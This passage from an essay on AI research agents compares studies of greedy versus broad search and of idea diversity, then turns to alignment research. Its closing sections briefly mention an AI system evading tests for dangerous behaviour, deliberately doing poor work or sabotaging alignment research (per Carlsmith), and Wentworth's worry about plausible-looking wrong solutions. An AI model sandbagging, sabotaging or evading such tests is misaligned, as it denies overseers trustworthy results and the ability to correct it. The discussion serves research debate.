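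This seems to support a varied community, but critics have found serious problems with the model. Jason McKenzie Alexander, Johannes Himmelreich and Christopher Thompson argued in 2015 that errors in the model had produced some of the conclusions, and that deliberately seeking new approaches need not be the best strategy. Johanna Thoma pointed out the same year that the original results favour a community made up only of mavericks, so they do not support a division of labour. She blamed implausible assumptions about how scientists search. In her own version, a mixture of scientists who explore and scientists who build on others' work did have an advantage, as long as scientists could move far enough from their current approach.

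The simulations therefore don't show how many mavericks a field needs. Simpler arithmetic supports the argument that a shared preference could be harmful when many agents are copies of a few models. If 100 researchers make independent attempts on one ambitious problem, the chance that at least one succeeds is 87%, and the expected value is about 35. If 100 agents all try the same approach, the chance stays at 2% and the expected value at 0.8. If the 100 agents have five distinct approaches between them, the expected value is about 3.8.

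Human researchers are not fully independent either, since they read the same papers and follow the same fashions. But they differ in training, equipment and stubbornness, and some will pursue an idea for years after their colleagues have given up on it. Measurements show that agents' ideas are more alike than those in human papers, and Tang and Yang found that switching to a different model added little variety. No study has measured how many discoveries a field misses as a result, so the size of the effect is a guess.

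Agents also have an advantage here, because an operator can assign them to different problems, whereas no funder can order 50 professors to abandon the most fashionable topic. Wen and colleagues got much more progress out of their agents by giving each one a different vague starting direction, which took almost no extra effort. The danger is greater if thousands of unconnected users each ask a similar model for a promising project, because nobody can then direct the agents to different problems.

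### Greedy and broad search

Experiments with agents can test part of this argument, though they mostly examine the choice of methods for a fixed problem. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2025) compared three agents on eight machine learning tasks and concluded that trying a wide range of ideas worked better than repeatedly refining one.

A larger version qualifies this conclusion. In *FML-bench*, Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) ran six agents on 18 tasks, such as reducing forgetting or protecting the privacy of training data. Each agent got working code and 100 attempts to improve it. All six used GPT-5.4 and the same code-editing tool, so they differed mainly in how they searched for improvements.

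The simplest agent was a version of Karpathy's autoresearch, a greedy search that keeps only changes that improve the score. The AI Scientist-v2 keeps a tree of partial solutions and can return to an earlier branch. Their average improvements were almost identical, 0.192 for autoresearch and 0.193 for The AI Scientist-v2, on a scale where 1 usually means going from the worst possible score to the best. The original AI Scientist, which had represented broad exploration in the first study, tied for last.

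Zou and colleagues then divided the tasks into nine where opportunities for improvement were dense and nine where they were sparse. Autoresearch came first on the dense tasks with a score of 0.349, but sixth out of seven on the sparse tasks with 0.035.

The team built the seventh agent to test this explanation. It begins with greedy search. If it makes almost no progress for 50 steps, it switches to developing up to three branches, each of which has to start from a different kind of mechanism, not just different settings. This adaptive agent scored 0.345 on the dense tasks and 0.071 on the sparse ones, where it came first. Its overall average was 0.208.

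The result makes intuitive sense because a greedy agent cannot pass through a worse design to reach a better one. This hardly matters if most small changes help, but if few do, the agent can use all its attempts on variations of a design that small changes can no longer improve.

The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the ranking suggests, because Zou and colleagues sorted the tasks after seeing the results. For each run they calculated

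density = Σ improvement / Σ (distance from the original code / greatest distance reached)

and averaged the values for each task. Both sums include only the steps that beat the original code, so failed steps don't count at all. A task where one change in a hundred helped, but helped enormously, could therefore qualify as dense. The formula says more about how large the gains were than about how common they were. It also uses the agents' own runs, so a task on which autoresearch made large gains was more likely to end up in the dense group.

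The adaptive agent also had an advantage because its thresholds relied on how far earlier agents had moved from the original code on the same tasks. Each agent ran only three times per task, and the results varied widely. On one continual-learning task, The AI Scientist-v2 averaged 0.349 ± 0.339. The adaptive agent's lead of 0.208 over 0.193 could easily change with more runs.

The number of distinct kinds of solution an agent tried was almost uncorrelated with its final score (rank correlation 0.01). Higher scores were weakly correlated with moving far from the original code and with making changes in a few consistent directions. Trying many kinds of solution is evidently not enough if they all stay close to the starting point. OpenEvolve, which imitates natural selection on a population of programs, produced the most distinct solutions but moved the least far, and it came fourth of the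 original six.

### Making agents less varied

*What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* (Audran-Reiss, Armengol Estapé et al., 2025), a study led by researchers at Meta, directly changed how varied agents' ideas were. It first examined 11,000 runs on MLE-bench, a set of 75 tasks from the data science competition site Kaggle. Agents whose first few ideas involved a wider range of model designs tended to win more medals. But stronger language models also produced more varied ideas, so this correlation can't show that the variety caused the success.

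The experiment compared normal and altered prompts for two agents running on DeepSeek R1. The normal prompts asked for varied ideas and told the agents to start with simple ideas and move to more complex ones. The altered prompts dropped both instructions and asked for similar ideas. With the altered prompts, an agent's first five ideas used at most two kinds of design on 70% of tasks, up from 40%. On 22 tasks, with ten runs each, the share of attempts that won a medal fell by 6.9 percentage points for one agent and 8.4 for the other.

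About half of this drop came from two tasks that involved converting written text into its spoken form. The less varied agents kept trying to use the same language model, T5, and running out of time. The normal agents sometimes made this mistake too, but they had other ideas to try.

Variety helped here mainly because an agent with several plans was more likely to have one it could carry out. That is a good reason for an agent to consider several methods. It is also an argument for tractability, since the agents succeeded by finding something they could finish. But it gives little evidence about whether agents should attempt more important problems. Audran-Reiss and colleagues expect this benefit to matter less as agents get better at writing code, and variety to matter more as a way of exploring.

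The altered prompts may also have done some harm for other reasons. An agent no longer told to start with a simple solution might fail more often even if its ideas are just as varied. The team also tested changing the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. This had no effect on the medal rate, though the team suspects that it affected more than the variety of ideas.

The two studies disagree about variety less than they appear to. Audran-Reiss and colleagues counted the kinds of design in an agent's first five plans, while Zou and colleagues grouped all the code it produced over 100 steps. An agent could open with five sensible alternatives and then concentrate on the best one, which would look varied in the first study and focused in the second. That is probably a good strategy for a single agent with a clear score, but a hundred agents doing the same would still need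 different starting points.

### Alignment research

The strongest objection to choosing tractable problems applies to fields where many small results may not add up to what people need. AI alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, may be such a field. In the model above, 50 small successes are worth 50, but if a safe system depends on one result that nobody has, 50 successes on other problems may be worth very little.

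Suppose, for example, that three tests for dangerous behaviour each miss 10% of cases. If their failures are independent, the three together miss only 0.1%, and each additional test helps. If they all miss the same cases, together they still miss 10%, and the three papers that introduced them have achieved no more than one would have. A system that understood the tests and tried to evade them could make shared failures more likely.

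John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, argues in *The Field of AI Alignment: A Postmortem, and What To Do About It* (2024) that people in the field already avoid its central problems. He compares them to the man in the old joke who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. He blames selection more than laziness. Newcomers who attempt the hard problems mostly have nothing to show for it, while those who find something easier produce results, attract funding and train the next newcomers. Over time, the field fills up with people who work on problems where they can show progress.

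If Wentworth is right, agents could make an existing fault worse, because they learn from the field's papers and are much cheaper to run on the kind of question those papers address. But his charge depends on his view of which problems are central, and many alignment researchers disagree with that view. A researcher who thinks current models are a good guide to future ones can reasonably see the same experiments as work on the main problem.

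The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He treats evaluation as a central difficulty, because people can rely on automated research only if they can tell good work from bad. Evaluation is easier for empirical work, where experiments provide feedback, than for conceptual work, such as judging whether an argument for a system's safety is sound. He also takes seriously the possibility of an AI system deliberately doing poor work or sabotaging the research.

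Consistent with this distinction, agents succeeded on alignment problems with a score but retreated early in the shadow evaluations. An organisation that simply gave these agents more computing power would probably get a lot of empirical work but much less progress on questions without a score.

Carlsmith replies to this worry that empirical work can help with the rest. Better methods for checking AI output or detecting deception would make it easier to trust what an AI system says about conceptual questions. Jan Leike, then working on alignment at OpenAI, made a related argument in *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022). He argued that people do not have to solve the whole problem themselves if they can build a system aligned enough to help with the remainder. On this view, modest results matter because each one makes the next easier to get and to check.

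Wentworth argues in *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025) that early AI research agents may, without any intention to deceive, produce solutions that look right but are wrong. People would accept these solutions because they could not tell that they were wrong. More empirical results would help only if they made people better at spotting such errors.

An experiment could narrow the disagreement. Researchers could give agents conceptual questions on which experts have already found a subtle mistake, mix sound answers with flawed ones, and see whether new checking methods help people tell them apart. Success on questions unlike those used to develop the methods would support Carlsmith and Leike. But if the methods helped only where there was already a score, putting most agents on tractable alignment problems would look much more like a mistake.
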